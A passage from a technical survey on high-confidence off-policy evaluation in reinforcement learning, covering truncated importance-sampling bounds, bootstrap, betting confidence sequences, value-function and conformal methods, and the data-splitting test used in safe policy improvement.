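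4. Rearranging gives a lower bound on E[Z̄]. Multiplying it by c turns Z̄ into Ȳ and √V_Z into √V_Y, and puts the factor c in the last term. Since c · E[Z̄] = E[Ȳ] ≤ μ, the result is a lower bound on μ.

The theorem in the paper is more general, because each value can have its own threshold c_i:

μ ≥ ( Σ 1/c_i )⁻¹ · [ Σ Y_i/c_i − 7n ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √( (ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) · Σ_{i,j} (Y_i/c_i − Y_j/c_j)² ) ].

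The values can be divided by different thresholds c_i and still give a bound on their common scale, because every X_i has an expected value of at most the same μ, whichever behavior policy produced it. Without this shared limit, such a bound would normally be impossible to recover. Here E[Z̄] ≤ μ · (1/n) Σ 1/c_i, so dividing a lower bound on E[Z̄] by the average of the 1/c_i gives a lower bound on μ. Thomas and colleagues use one threshold for all trajectories in their experiments.

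Here is the single-threshold bound for n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 10, with a truncated mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Since ln(2/0.05) is 3.689, the variance term is √(2 × 3.689/10,000) = 0.0272 and the range term is 7 × 10 × 3.689/(3 × 9,999) = 0.0086. The bound is

0.5 − 0.0086 − 0.0272 = 0.464.

Hoeffding's inequality on the same truncated values would subtract 0.122 and give 0.378.

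The user can also fix a performance floor and solve for δ. In this example, a floor of 0.45 gives δ = 0.0038, so the data support the claim "performance is at least 0.45" with 99.6% confidence. A δ found this way works like a p-value, and the user has to choose the floor without looking at the data.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher c keeps more of the true mean but widens the margin. With c = 1,000 in the worked example, the range term alone would be 0.86, and the bound would be negative unless the higher threshold raised the truncated mean by more than a third of a point. With a very low c, nearly every positive value becomes c, and the bound can't exceed c. The best c depends on n, since more data shrink the range term and allow a higher threshold. Thomas plots the bound against c for samples from a skewed distribution with a mean of 100. Too high a c lowers the bound most when the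 sample is small, which is also when a tight bound matters most.

The proof treats c as a fixed number. If the user chooses c using the same data, the scaled values all depend on one another through c, so Maurer and Pontil's theorem no longer applies. The expected value of Y_i/c also no longer equals E[Y_i]/c, because c is random and correlated with Y_i. A user who tried a hundred thresholds and reported the highest resulting bound would be selecting for bounds that happen to be too high, and the error probability could be well above δ.

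Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data. They use 1/20 of the trajectories to choose c and compute the bound on the remaining 19/20. For each possible c, they take the truncated mean and variance from the small part, insert the size of the large part for n, and so predict the bound:

predicted bound(c) = Ȳ_small − √( 2V_small · ln(2/δ) / n_large ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n_large − 1)).

They pick the c with the highest prediction among values of at least 1. If the prediction is wrong and c is a bad choice, the bound is looser but still valid, because c is chosen using only the small part and is therefore a fixed number with respect to the large part.

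The share of 1/20 comes from preliminary experiments, and Thomas later used 1/5 in his dissertation. Setting aside 1/20 of the data increases the variance term by under 3%, and setting aside 1/5 increases it by 12%. But 1/20 of a small data set may contain none of the large values that determine a good threshold. Ideally, Thomas would add trajectories to the small part one at a time until the improvement in the threshold no longer justified the data used, but he leaves open how to do this. The 2015 paper calls its selection scheme ad hoc.

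In their Bing analysis two years earlier, Bottou and colleagues used a simpler rule. They set c to the fifth-largest importance weight in the data and gave every trajectory with a weight at or above it a value of zero. Because the threshold comes from the same data as the bound, their confidence level is only approximate, as they acknowledge. Setting large values to zero also lowers the estimate more than reducing them to c. In Thomas's 2015 grid-world experiments, their approximate bound was lower than the exact truncated one every time, even when both used ordinary importance sampling.

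*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) uses concentration inequalities to optimize truncation boundaries. It reports that truncated estimators outperform the classical ones in simulations, including off-policy evaluation.

### How much data a bound needs

For a rough estimate of the data required, ignore the range term and set the variance term equal to the margin the user can accept:

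n ≈ 2 · variance · ln(2/δ) / margin².

In the two-action example, suppose every return is close to 1. The variance of the importance-weighted returns is then the mean squared weight minus 1, which is 10.9 for 5 steps and 19,800 for 20 steps. For a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 8,000 trajectories for 5 steps and 14.6 million for 20 steps.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only doubles the data required, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. Halving the margin quadruples the data required, and quadrupling the number of steps multiplies it by more than 1,800.

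These figures are for untruncated values, and they are too low because they omit the range term. Including it raises the requirement to about 11,000 trajectories when the largest weight is about 19, and to about 33 million when the largest weight is about 127,000.

Truncation is most useful when the new policy is much better than the floor. Suppose the 20-step policy, whose true performance is 1, has to pass a floor of 0.5. Without truncation, this takes about 3.7 million trajectories. With c near 1,570, the truncated mean falls to 0.64, but the range term shrinks by a factor of 81 and the variance by a factor of 37, so about 370,000 trajectories are enough. If the floor is 0.9, truncation doesn't help. The single sequence with action 1 at all 20 steps contributes 12% of the expected value, so any c low enough to reduce the margin much would bring the truncated mean below the floor. Truncation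 also can't make up for data that rarely contain what the new policy would do.

A different approach avoids the largest weight by assuming something about the variance of the weights. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, point out that for continuous actions a largest weight may not exist. If both policies choose a number from a normal distribution, and the evaluation policy's distribution is wider, the weight has no upper limit. They use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean squared weight d₂ to be finite. For returns between 0 and 1,

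μ ≥ X̄ − √( (1 − δ) · d₂ / (δn) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.1 would take about 22,500 trajectories for 5 steps and 38 million for 20 steps. That isn't much worse than Maurer and Pontil's bound at 95% confidence, but the data requirement now grows with 1/δ instead of its logarithm, so going to 99.9% would multiply it by more than 50. The user also needs to know d₂, which depends on how often the environment leads to each state.

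The truncated bound needs neither assumption. Thomas and colleagues state their theorem for bounded variables, but the proof uses only the truncated values, which lie between 0 and c even if the original values have no upper limit. Thomas's dissertation lists the truncated bound, along with Anderson's, as suitable for variables with no upper bound.

### Two tests from 2015

In the mountain-car task described above, Thomas and colleagues started from a suboptimal behavior policy and obtained the evaluation policy by moving its parameters in a direction that should improve it. The 100,000 importance-weighted returns had an average of 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were:

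| Inequality | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (truncated) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Performance can't be negative, so the last two results are worthless. Solving either formula for the range b gives about 1.5 × 10⁹, a little below the 10^9.4 in the paper's text. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because both bounds are useless with either value.

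For this sample size, ε in Anderson's bound is 0.0043, so the bound sets the 430 largest values to zero, which lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055. Fewer than half a percent of the trajectories therefore account for about 70% of the estimate.

The best threshold for the truncated bound was around 100, which lowers only the most extreme values. One trajectory can then add at most 0.001 to the average, and the range term is about 0.009. The remaining 0.028 or so of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the variance term and the truncation itself. If c were as large as b, the truncated bound would equal Maurer and Pontil's bound of −129,703.

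The other test used the advertising simulator for the Fortune 50 company. Thomas and colleagues computed bounds from up to about 20 million trajectories and averaged the results over ten trials. Theorem 1 gave clearly tighter bounds than Anderson's and Maurer and Pontil's inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22 clicks per visitor. If that bound came from 20 million trajectories, b was around 80,000 clicks, which is far smaller than in mountain car but still large enough to make Hoeffding's inequality useless.

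The bounds given earlier for the new policy, 0.077 from 2 million trajectories and 0.0803 from 5 million, are truncated bounds from this test. Two million trajectories is a lot of data for detecting a gain of an eighth over the old policy's 0.0765. If clicks are independent, a live trial of the new policy with fewer than 35,000 visitors could have shown an improvement using Maurer and Pontil's inequality. But the site had enough traffic to collect 2 million records under the old policy in days, without showing anyone the new policy's advertisements.

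Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy for a million simulated visitors and recomputed the bound from all 6 million trajectories. The paper gives the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since the policy's true rate is 0.086. Anderson's inequality wouldn't have applied to the combined data set because the data came from two policies.

They also used the backward calculation to plot the confidence for every possible lower bound. A manager can use this curve to see how strongly the data rule out a loss of a given size or support a gain.

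Both tests are simulations that show how tight the bounds are for particular pairs of policies. The proof establishes that the bounds are valid, and the exact ones are usually more cautious than they need to be. In another 2015 simulation, Thomas drew samples of 5 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution a million times and computed 95% lower bounds. The guarantee allows a bound to be too high in at most 5% of cases, but neither the truncated bound nor Anderson's was ever too high. Student's t-test and the bootstrap are less cautious, but their guarantees are only approximate.

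### Bounding a harm from above

Truncation is valid only for lower bounds because it reduces the expected value, which makes a lower bound more cautious but can make an upper bound too low. Suppose every trajectory in the 20-step example causes a harm of 1, and the user truncates the weighted harms at 1,570 before computing an upper bound on their mean. With enough data, the upper bound will settle near 0.64, below the new policy's expected harm of 1.

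The values also have to be non-negative. Step 2 of the proof fails for a negative value, because dividing by c no longer puts it between 0 and 1. Raising negative values to zero would fix this but would increase the mean, so the lower bound could be too high. This requirement rules out ordinary per-decision importance sampling, so Thomas uses his normalized version with the truncated bound.

To bound a harm from above, the user can instead bound its absence from below. Let H be a trajectory's harm on a scale from 0 to 1, for example 1 if a patient has a severe reaction and 0 otherwise. Then 1 − H also lies between 0 and 1, and the user can treat it as a return. For each logged trajectory the user computes w · (1 − H), where w is the importance weight, and applies the truncated bound. If the result is L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

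expected harm under the new policy ≤ 1 − L.

A lower bound of 0.97 on the absence of harm thus gives an upper bound of 0.03 on the harm.

Each harm should be subtracted from b before it is weighted. Weighting first also gives non-negative numbers, but most of them would be close to b, with a long tail towards zero, and any threshold low enough to help would cut almost all of them. Thomas makes the same point about upper bounds on performance and recommends reversing the returns before weighting them.

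Replacing H with 1 − H before weighting also keeps the bound valid when actions are missing from the log. In the hospital example, the standard drug fails for 20% of patients, and the new policy would give 30% of patients an untried drug. The average of wH converges to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, as if the untried drug never failed. The average of w(1 − H) converges to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the upper bound on the failure rate approaches 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, which is the rate if the untried drug always fails.

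This method needs a lot of data when harms are rare. If only 1% of trajectories are harmful, 1 − H is almost always 1, and w(1 − H) varies as much as the weights do. In the 5-step example, if a harm occurs with probability 0.01 whatever the actions, getting an upper bound of 0.02 takes more than 800,000 trajectories. When the user knows b and it is small, as it is here, Maurer and Pontil's inequality can bound the mean of wH from above without truncation. This takes only about 33,000 trajectories, because wH is zero for 99% of them. The second method is safe only if the log covers every action the new policy might take.

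## Tighter bounds and the assumptions they add

The truncated bound needs little more than independent trajectories and known action probabilities, but it is usually far more conservative than the user's chosen confidence level requires. With more assumptions, the user can often get a tighter bound from the same log. Some of these assumptions do less harm as the log grows, but others can leave the bound wrong however long the log is, and the user can't detect the error from the log.

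### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

The simplest extra assumption is that X̄, the average of the importance-weighted returns, follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this becomes approximately true as n grows. Thomas and colleagues then apply Student's t-test, which gives

μ ≥ X̄ − t · S / √n,

where S is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.65 for a 95% bound and a large n). The formula has no range term. For 10,000 values with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 0.016. The truncated bound's margin for the same figures, with a threshold of 10, was 0.036.

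The bootstrap does without the normal distribution and uses the log itself to estimate how much the average would vary. The user draws n values from the log at random, with replacement, and averages them. Thomas and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages. In the plain version of the method, the average 5% of the way up the list is the 95% lower bound. They use a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which replaces the 5% with

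Φ( z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)) ).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a 95% bound. The correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled averages that fall below the original average, and a depends on how unevenly the average changes when the user leaves out one value at a time. Both are zero when there is no skew, and the formula then gives 5%. A long right tail makes both positive and raises the bound.

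Thomas and colleagues tested the three bounds in 2015 on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long right tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they drew 100,000 samples of each size and counted how often each 95% lower bound exceeded the mean. The truncated bound never did. BCa's error rate stayed close to the allowed 5% at every sample size. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as n grew.

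The t-test is cautious here because, in right-skewed data, the average and the standard deviation tend to be too high or too low together. An unusually high average comes from a sample with several very large values. These also raise S, so the margin is widest when the average is too high, and the lower bound seldom exceeds the true mean. A sample that happens to miss the large values has a low average and a small S, so an upper bound, X̄ + t · S/√n, is too low more often than it should be. A standard correction to the normal approximation puts the error rates of nominal 95% bounds at about

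0.05 − 0.11 · skewness/√n for the lower bound and 0.05 + 0.11 · skewness/√n for the upper bound.

The gamma distribution in the test has a skewness of 1.41. For n = 20, this gives error rates of about 1.5% for the lower bound and 8.5% for the upper bound. For n = 2,000, they are about 4.7% and 5.3%.

Importance weights can be far more skewed than that. In the two-action example with 20 steps, 1,000 trajectories and every return equal to 1, a nominal 95% upper bound from the t-test would be below the true performance in more than 70% of data sets, while the lower bound would almost never be above it. The central limit theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be, and Jiang and Xie warn that asymptotic results hide the term that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

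The same asymmetry makes these methods risky for bounding harms from above. Suppose that the two policies are identical and that the log contains 100 trajectories, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. In 37% of such logs there is no harm, and both the t-test and the bootstrap then give an upper bound of zero. Replacing a harm H with 1 − H before weighting usually helps, because the long tail of the weights then makes the bound more cautious, but it can't help here. All the weights are 1, so the values 1 − H are skewed to the left, and the lower bound on the absence of harm equals 1 in the same 37% of logs.

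An algorithm that relies on either approximation is only semi-safe (later papers say "quasi-Seldonian"). Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers routinely use BCa, and that if the environment changes over time, the error from assuming normality may be minor compared with the error from assuming a fixed environment. This defence is reasonable for lower bounds on performance from thousands of trajectories with moderate weights, but much weaker for upper bounds on rare harms.

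### Bootstrapping with a learned model

The bootstrap works with any estimator, including ones whose terms are not independent. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, use it with a model of the environment, because exact bounds need more data than a robot can usually collect. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw n trajectories from the log at random, with replacement.
2. Fit a model of the environment's transition probabilities to them.
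3. Simulate the evaluation policy in the model and average its returns.
4. Repeat this B times, sort the B averages, and take the one at position δB as the lower bound.

Model-based estimates use no importance weights, so they vary much less, but the model can be wrong in two ways. The log may contain no data for some state and action, so the user has to assume something about what happens there. Or the true environment may be outside the class of models the user fits, so the estimates converge to the wrong value as the data grow.

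The bootstrap can't detect either problem, because every resampled data set leads to the same mistake. In the hospital example, if the model treats the untried drug like the standard one, the bootstrap estimates and the lower bound will all be close to 0.8, although the true rate could be as low as 0.56. Hanna and colleagues note that pessimistic assumptions about missing data would in practice keep the bound from being too high. In this example, a model that assumes the untried drug always fails gives an estimate of 0.56.

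Hanna and colleagues also prove a limit on the model's error:

|estimate − true value| ≤ 2 · L · r_max · √( 2 · E[ w · log(p/p̂) ] ).

L is the number of steps, r_max is the largest reward, w is a logged trajectory's importance weight, and p and p̂ are the trajectory's probabilities under the evaluation policy in the real environment and in the model. Rewards are between 0 and r_max, so the error can't exceed L · r_max, and the formula gives a tighter limit only when the expectation is below 1/8. The paper therefore uses the formula only to describe where models are likely to fail, and doesn't subtract this limit from the bootstrap bound.

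For cases without a good model, the paper combines the bootstrap with a weighted version of the doubly robust estimator, which uses a model only to reduce the variance of step-wise weighted importance sampling. This estimator converges to the right value even when the model is wrong. But it still uses importance weights, so it can be less accurate than the model alone when the weights vary a lot. In 2016 tests on two tasks, both methods needed far less data than bounds based on importance sampling alone.

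Work on this approach continues. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model to generate new trajectories for the bootstrap, in problems with few enough states to list in a table. It describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from a mix of real and synthetic data.

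### Self-normalized bounds

The usual inequalities don't cover weighted importance sampling. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound for it in contextual bandits. Each record in a contextual bandit problem covers a single decision, in which the system observes a context, such as facts about a visitor, then takes one action and receives one reward.

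Their proof uses an Efron–Stein inequality, which limits how far an estimate strays from its expected value by asking how much it would change if a fresh draw replaced each record in turn. The measure of this change is

V = Σ_k E[ ( W_k/Z + W′_k/Z^(k) )² ],

where W_k is the weight of record k and Z is the sum of all the weights. W′_k is the weight of a fresh action drawn in the same context, and Z^(k) is the sum after the replacement. The expectation is over fresh actions, given all the contexts and the first k weights. A single record with an enormous weight can't make V enormous, because its share of the total is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of at least 2,

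μ ≥ B · (estimate − ε) − √( x/(2n) ), where ε = √( 2(V + U) · (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) ).

The theorem replaces a negative value of estimate − ε with zero. For a 95% bound, x is 3.69. U is the average of V over the actions the behavior policy might have taken, and the last term accounts for the randomness of the contexts. B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of weighted importance sampling and falls as the policies diverge.

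This bound is meant for mismatched policies. With 10,000 records and identical policies, the theorem as stated gives a margin of about 0.09, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality. If the two policies always choose different actions, V stays of order 1 and the bound is not useful, however much data is available.

The proof also assumes "one-hot" rewards, meaning that in each context exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. This fits a classifier that learns only whether its chosen label was right, but not the advertising problem, where a visitor may ignore every advertisement. Computing V, U and B exactly can take time exponential in the number of actions, so Kuzborskij and colleagues approximate them by simulation. The simulation error slightly raises the error probability.

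They use the bound to choose among candidate policies by picking the one with the highest lower bound. In their 2021 experiments, the bound was tighter than the main competing bounds and led to better choices. Testing many policies on the same data makes the highest bound more likely to be too high. Rawat describes a method from 2024 that reduces large weights smoothly with a logarithm and gives bounds that remain valid for selection.

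### Betting against a value

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, get a lower bound from an imaginary gambler. To test whether the evaluation policy's performance could be as low as v, a skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it is higher. Before seeing record i, she chooses a stake λ_i between 0 and 1/v, using only the earlier records. The record then multiplies her wealth by

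1 + λ_i · (X_i − v),

where X_i is the importance-weighted reward. If v is the true performance, this factor averages 1 whatever stake she chooses, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, from 1939, covers any fair game that starts with a wealth of 1 and can't go below zero. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, a skeptic who multiplies her wealth by 20 has therefore either been lucky, with a probability of at most 5%, or has bet against a false value. The lower bound is the smallest v against which she hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

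In the two-action example with one step and a reward that is always 1, X_i is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the true performance is 1. Against v = 1, a stake of 0.5 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 or 0.6, which average 1. Against v = 0.5, the same stake multiplies it by 1.65 or 0.85, so her wealth typically grows by 18% per record and reaches 20, enough to rule out v = 0.5, after about 18 records. Maurer and Pontil's inequality would need about 68 records to rule out that value.

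Since X_i is never negative, the smallest possible factor is 1 − λ_i · v, which can't be below zero. A very large weight can only increase the skeptic's wealth, so the bound doesn't require an upper limit on the weights or truncation. It also doesn't need separate data for tuning. The proof requires only that the skeptic choose each stake before seeing the record it applies to, so poorly chosen stakes loosen the bound without invalidating it.

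The published theorems are for one-step decisions, but their proofs require only independent, non-negative values with the right mean. Treating each whole trajectory as one record therefore gives a bound on performance over many steps. In the 20-step example, ruling out a performance of 0.5 takes about 53,000 trajectories on average with the best fixed stake, compared with about 370,000 for the truncated bound with a well-chosen threshold. Both methods would need somewhat more in practice, because users have to learn the stake or threshold from data.

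The betting argument also solves the problem of the user who collects more data whenever a bound is disappointing. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ, so the bounds L₁, L₂, … after each record satisfy

Pr( μ ≥ L_n for every n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such a series is called a confidence sequence. The user can look after every record and stop whenever they like.

Karampatziakis and colleagues use a confidence sequence for what they call gated deployment. A new policy stays in a staging area while the old one continues to collect data, and it goes live as soon as the confidence sequence shows that it is better. In a 2021 test on an image-classification task, where the new policy was better by about 0.17, this took 657 records at δ = 0.01. An A/B test with its own confidence sequence took 440, with 220 for each policy. Gated deployment needed 217 more records, but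 it exposes nobody to the new policy before it has passed, whereas the A/B test would still run the new policy 220 times if it were worse.

Their main algorithm adds a second bet, on the fact that the expected weight is 1. In simulations of 1,000 sequences of 100,000 records each, the error rate with both bets was just under the allowed 5%. With only the bet on rewards, the bounds were more cautious than necessary. The second bet requires a known largest weight, which can be a serious drawback. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, give the example of a trial in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1000. Most of the weights for treated patients are 5, but a bound that depends on the largest weight has to allow for 1,000.

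Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore keep the single bet and extend it to behavior policies that change as they learn, provided the log records the probability of each action at the time. They also add a reward predictor, as in the doubly robust estimator. An ordinary predictor could make a value as low as minus the largest weight, which could bankrupt the skeptic, so they cap the prediction at k divided by the record's weight. No value is then below −k. A larger k makes better use of an accurate predictor on long logs, but it limits how much the skeptic can bet, which loosens the bound on short logs.

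A user with a finished log can tune the betting bound's stakes to the final sample size and take the highest of the bounds up to that point. In a 2022 simulation, the resulting 90% intervals were much narrower than those from the 2015 truncated bound, though the comparison was not comprehensive. The betting bound adds no assumption for a fixed log, so on this evidence the main reason to prefer the truncated bound is its simpler formula. More recent papers that extend these ideas include *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026).

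Confidence sequences make it tempting to keep collecting data for a long time, during which the policy's performance may change. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, performance changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the betting sequence no longer contained the true value. Their alternative sequence remains valid, but it bounds the average performance over the whole period so far, so a policy that used to be good can still have a high average after it has stopped working.

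### Value functions and visit frequencies

All these bounds except the model-based one multiply weights across steps, so the data they need can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two methods from 2020 avoid these products by assuming that the log records the full state, so that the Markov property holds. Rawat notes that this assumption generally reduces the smallest achievable variance from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps.

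Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, work with the evaluation policy's value function Q(s, a), which the doubly robust estimator also uses. The true Q is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the evaluation policy's next action. For any candidate Q, the residual of a logged transition is r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The true Q has residuals that average zero in every state. Simply squaring the residuals would confuse randomness in the environment with errors in Q, so Feng and colleagues multiply the residuals of pairs of transitions, weighted by how similar their states and actions are. The expected value of this loss is zero for the true Q and positive for every other function.

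The loss computed from a log won't be exactly zero even for the true Q, but a concentration inequality gives a threshold that it exceeds with probability at most δ. The lower bound on performance is then

min over Q in F of [ average Q at the starting states ], subject to loss(Q) ≤ threshold,

minus a small allowance for sampling the starting states. F is a class of functions that the user chooses. If F contains the true Q and its loss is below the threshold, the minimum can't be higher than the true performance. The method needs no action probabilities for the behavior policy. The threshold grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so making the effective horizon four times as long multiplies it by 16. In the two-action example, the same change would raise the mean squared weight to the fourth power.

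The guarantee depends on F containing the true Q, which is unknown to the user. Feng and colleagues want F to be rich enough to contain it but simple enough to give a tight bound. If F doesn't contain the true Q, the bound can be too high, and more data won't fix it.

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, use marginal importance sampling instead, with τ(s, a) as the ratio of visit frequencies that weights each reward. These ratios have to balance: the evaluation policy must arrive in each state as often as its visit frequency implies. To get an interval, they change how much each logged transition counts, giving transition i a probability p_i instead of 1/n, and find the lowest and highest performance that any allowed set of probabilities can produce:

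lower bound = min over p of [ max over τ of Σ p_i · τ(s_i, a_i) · r_i ], subject to balance and to distance(p, uniform) ≤ ξ/n.

For a two-sided 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The resulting interval resembles a bootstrap interval but takes two optimizations to compute instead of thousands.

The interval reaches its stated confidence level only in the limit of infinite data, although Dai and colleagues also analyse finite samples. Their main result assumes independent transitions and a set of features that can represent Q with no approximation error. If the features can't do this, the error is at most twice the largest gap between Q and its best approximation, but the user usually can't compute that gap.

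If the log leaves out part of the state, as the advertising records may, bounds based on importance sampling remain valid, but bounds based on Q or on visit frequencies may not.

### The whole distribution, or one outcome

To cover more than average performance, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the entire distribution of returns. For any level ν, they estimate the probability that the evaluation policy's return is at most ν by

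F̂(ν) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ ν},

where the last factor is 1 if trajectory i had a return of at most ν and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary importance-sampling average, so the truncated bound applies to it. (An upper bound on F(ν) can come from a lower bound on the probability of a return above ν.)

They do this at K chosen levels and divide δ among them. A distribution function never decreases, so a lower bound at one level also holds at every higher level, and an upper bound holds at every lower one. The result is a band that contains the whole function with probability at least 1 − δ. To bound any property of the distribution, the user finds the least favourable function inside the band. For the mean of returns between 0 and 1, this gives

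μ ≥ ∫₀¹ (1 − F₊(ν)) dν,

where F₊ is the upper edge of the band. The same band gives bounds on the median and on the average return in the worst 5% of cases, and all of them hold simultaneously. The price is moderate. Dividing 5% among 20 levels raises ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 6.7, which widens the variance term by about a third. Chandak and colleagues report that in their 2021 experiments the bounds on the mean and variance often nearly matched or beat bounds designed for those quantities alone. They also offer a bootstrap version that is often much tighter but only approximate. The method still uses products of weights, with the usual cost on long trajectories.

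For one-step decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* bounds the largest error in an estimated reward distribution. It then extends the bound to every policy in a class at once, so the user can search the class without invalidating the guarantee.

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the return of one new trajectory. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, start with a predictor of the return from the initial state x and give each logged trajectory a score for how far its return was from the prediction. They then weight the scores to reflect the evaluation policy. Trajectory i gets the share

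w(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( Σⱼ w(xⱼ, yⱼ) + w(x, y) ),

where y is a possible return of the new trajectory, and the remaining share goes to an infinite score. The interval contains every y whose score is at most the weighted 1 − δ quantile. It contains the new trajectory's return with probability at least 1 − δ, however bad the predictor is.

Here w(x, y) is the ratio of the probabilities of getting return y from x under the two policies. It depends on the environment, so the user has to estimate it. The coverage is then at least 1 − δ − Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error of the estimated weights on the behavior policy's data. Because Δ is unknown, the user can't calculate this guaranteed coverage in practice.

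The intervals in Foffano and colleagues' proposition cover the return of a single trajectory, although the paper describes them as covering the policy's value. The difference matters when deciding whether to deploy a policy. In the first advertising simulator, at least 91% of visitors don't click under either rule, so "no clicks" is a valid 90% prediction for one visitor under both, and no amount of data would make it useful for choosing between the rules. A doctor who wants to know what may happen to the next patient needs this kind of interval rather than a bound on the mean, but the 90% is an average over patients and can be lower for a particular group.

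### The methods compared

The table lists what each method assumes beyond the truncated bound.

| Method | Setting | Added assumption | Exact at finite n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test (Thomas and colleagues) | Trajectories | The average is normally distributed | No |
| BCa bootstrap (Thomas and colleagues) | Trajectories | Resampled averages vary as real ones would | No |
| Model-based bootstrap (Hanna and colleagues) | Trajectories with a recorded state | As for the bootstrap, and the model class contains the real environment | No |
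| Weighted doubly robust bootstrap (Hanna and colleagues) | Trajectories | Resampled estimates vary as real ones would | No |
| Self-normalized bound (Kuzborskij and colleagues) | One-step decisions | One action per context earns 1, all others 0 | Yes, apart from simulation error |
| Betting, one bet (Waudby-Smith and colleagues) | One-step decisions; the argument extends to trajectories | None | Yes, for every n at once |
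| Betting, two bets (Karampatziakis and colleagues) | One-step decisions | Known largest weight | Yes, for every n at once |
| Kernel Bellman bound (Feng and colleagues) | Discounted Markov problems | Full state recorded; the chosen class contains the true Q | Yes, if the class does |
| CoinDICE (Dai and colleagues) | Discounted Markov problems | Full state recorded; independent transitions; features can represent Q | No for the chi-squared interval |
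| Band for the return distribution (Chandak and colleagues) | Trajectories | The log covers every action the new policy might take | Yes; the bootstrap version is approximate |
| Conformal interval (Foffano and colleagues) | The return of one new trajectory | Known probability ratios for returns | Yes with known ratios, no with estimated ones |

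## High-confidence policy improvement: choosing a candidate and testing it

Most of the bounds so far apply to a single policy that the user fixed before looking at the data. A learning algorithm searches through many policies and proposes the one that looks best. If it searches and tests on the same records, the stated error probability no longer holds.

### Why the winner of a search needs its own test

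Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with two policies that are both worse than the performance floor ρ−. The algorithm computes a 1 − δ lower confidence bound on each policy's performance from the same data, and returns a policy if its bound is at least ρ−. Each test wrongly passes its policy with probability at most δ. The algorithm fails if either test is wrong, so its error probability can be as high as 2δ, or 10% for δ = 0.05. With k bad policies, it can reach kδ. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

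A real search covers far more than two policies. Suppose an advertising system distinguishes 50 types of visitor and can show each type one of two advertisements. Its log covers 40 visitors of each type, 2,000 in all, who each saw one of the two at random. Every visitor clicks with probability 0.5 whichever advertisement appears, so every policy's performance is exactly 0.5. If the search picks, for each type, the advertisement with more clicks in the log, it chooses among 2⁵⁰ policies, and the importance sampling estimate for its winner averages about 0.59. Maurer and Pontil's 95% lower bound for the winner, computed from the same log, exceeds a floor of 0.51 in more than 80% of cases.

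The inequality is exact only for a policy that doesn't depend on the data. Here the search has picked the policy whose estimate is inflated most by random errors in the log. With 2,000 fresh records, the estimate for the same policy averages 0.5, and the bound is above 0.51 in fewer than one case in a thousand.

The simplest version of such a search takes the policy with the highest lower bound and accepts it if that bound is at least ρ−. When Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments, the error rates were much too high. He compares it to a scientist forming a hypothesis from a study's data and then testing it on the same data.

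### One candidate, one test

Policy improvement needs only one policy that passes the safety test, so the 2015 algorithm tests a single candidate instead of many. It chooses the candidate πc using a search set with 1/5 of the trajectories, then uses a test set with the other 4/5 to compute one lower bound L on its performance. It returns πc only if L ≥ ρ−.

The split restores the error probability δ:

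1. Hold the search set fixed. The candidate is then a fixed policy, and the test set is independent of it.
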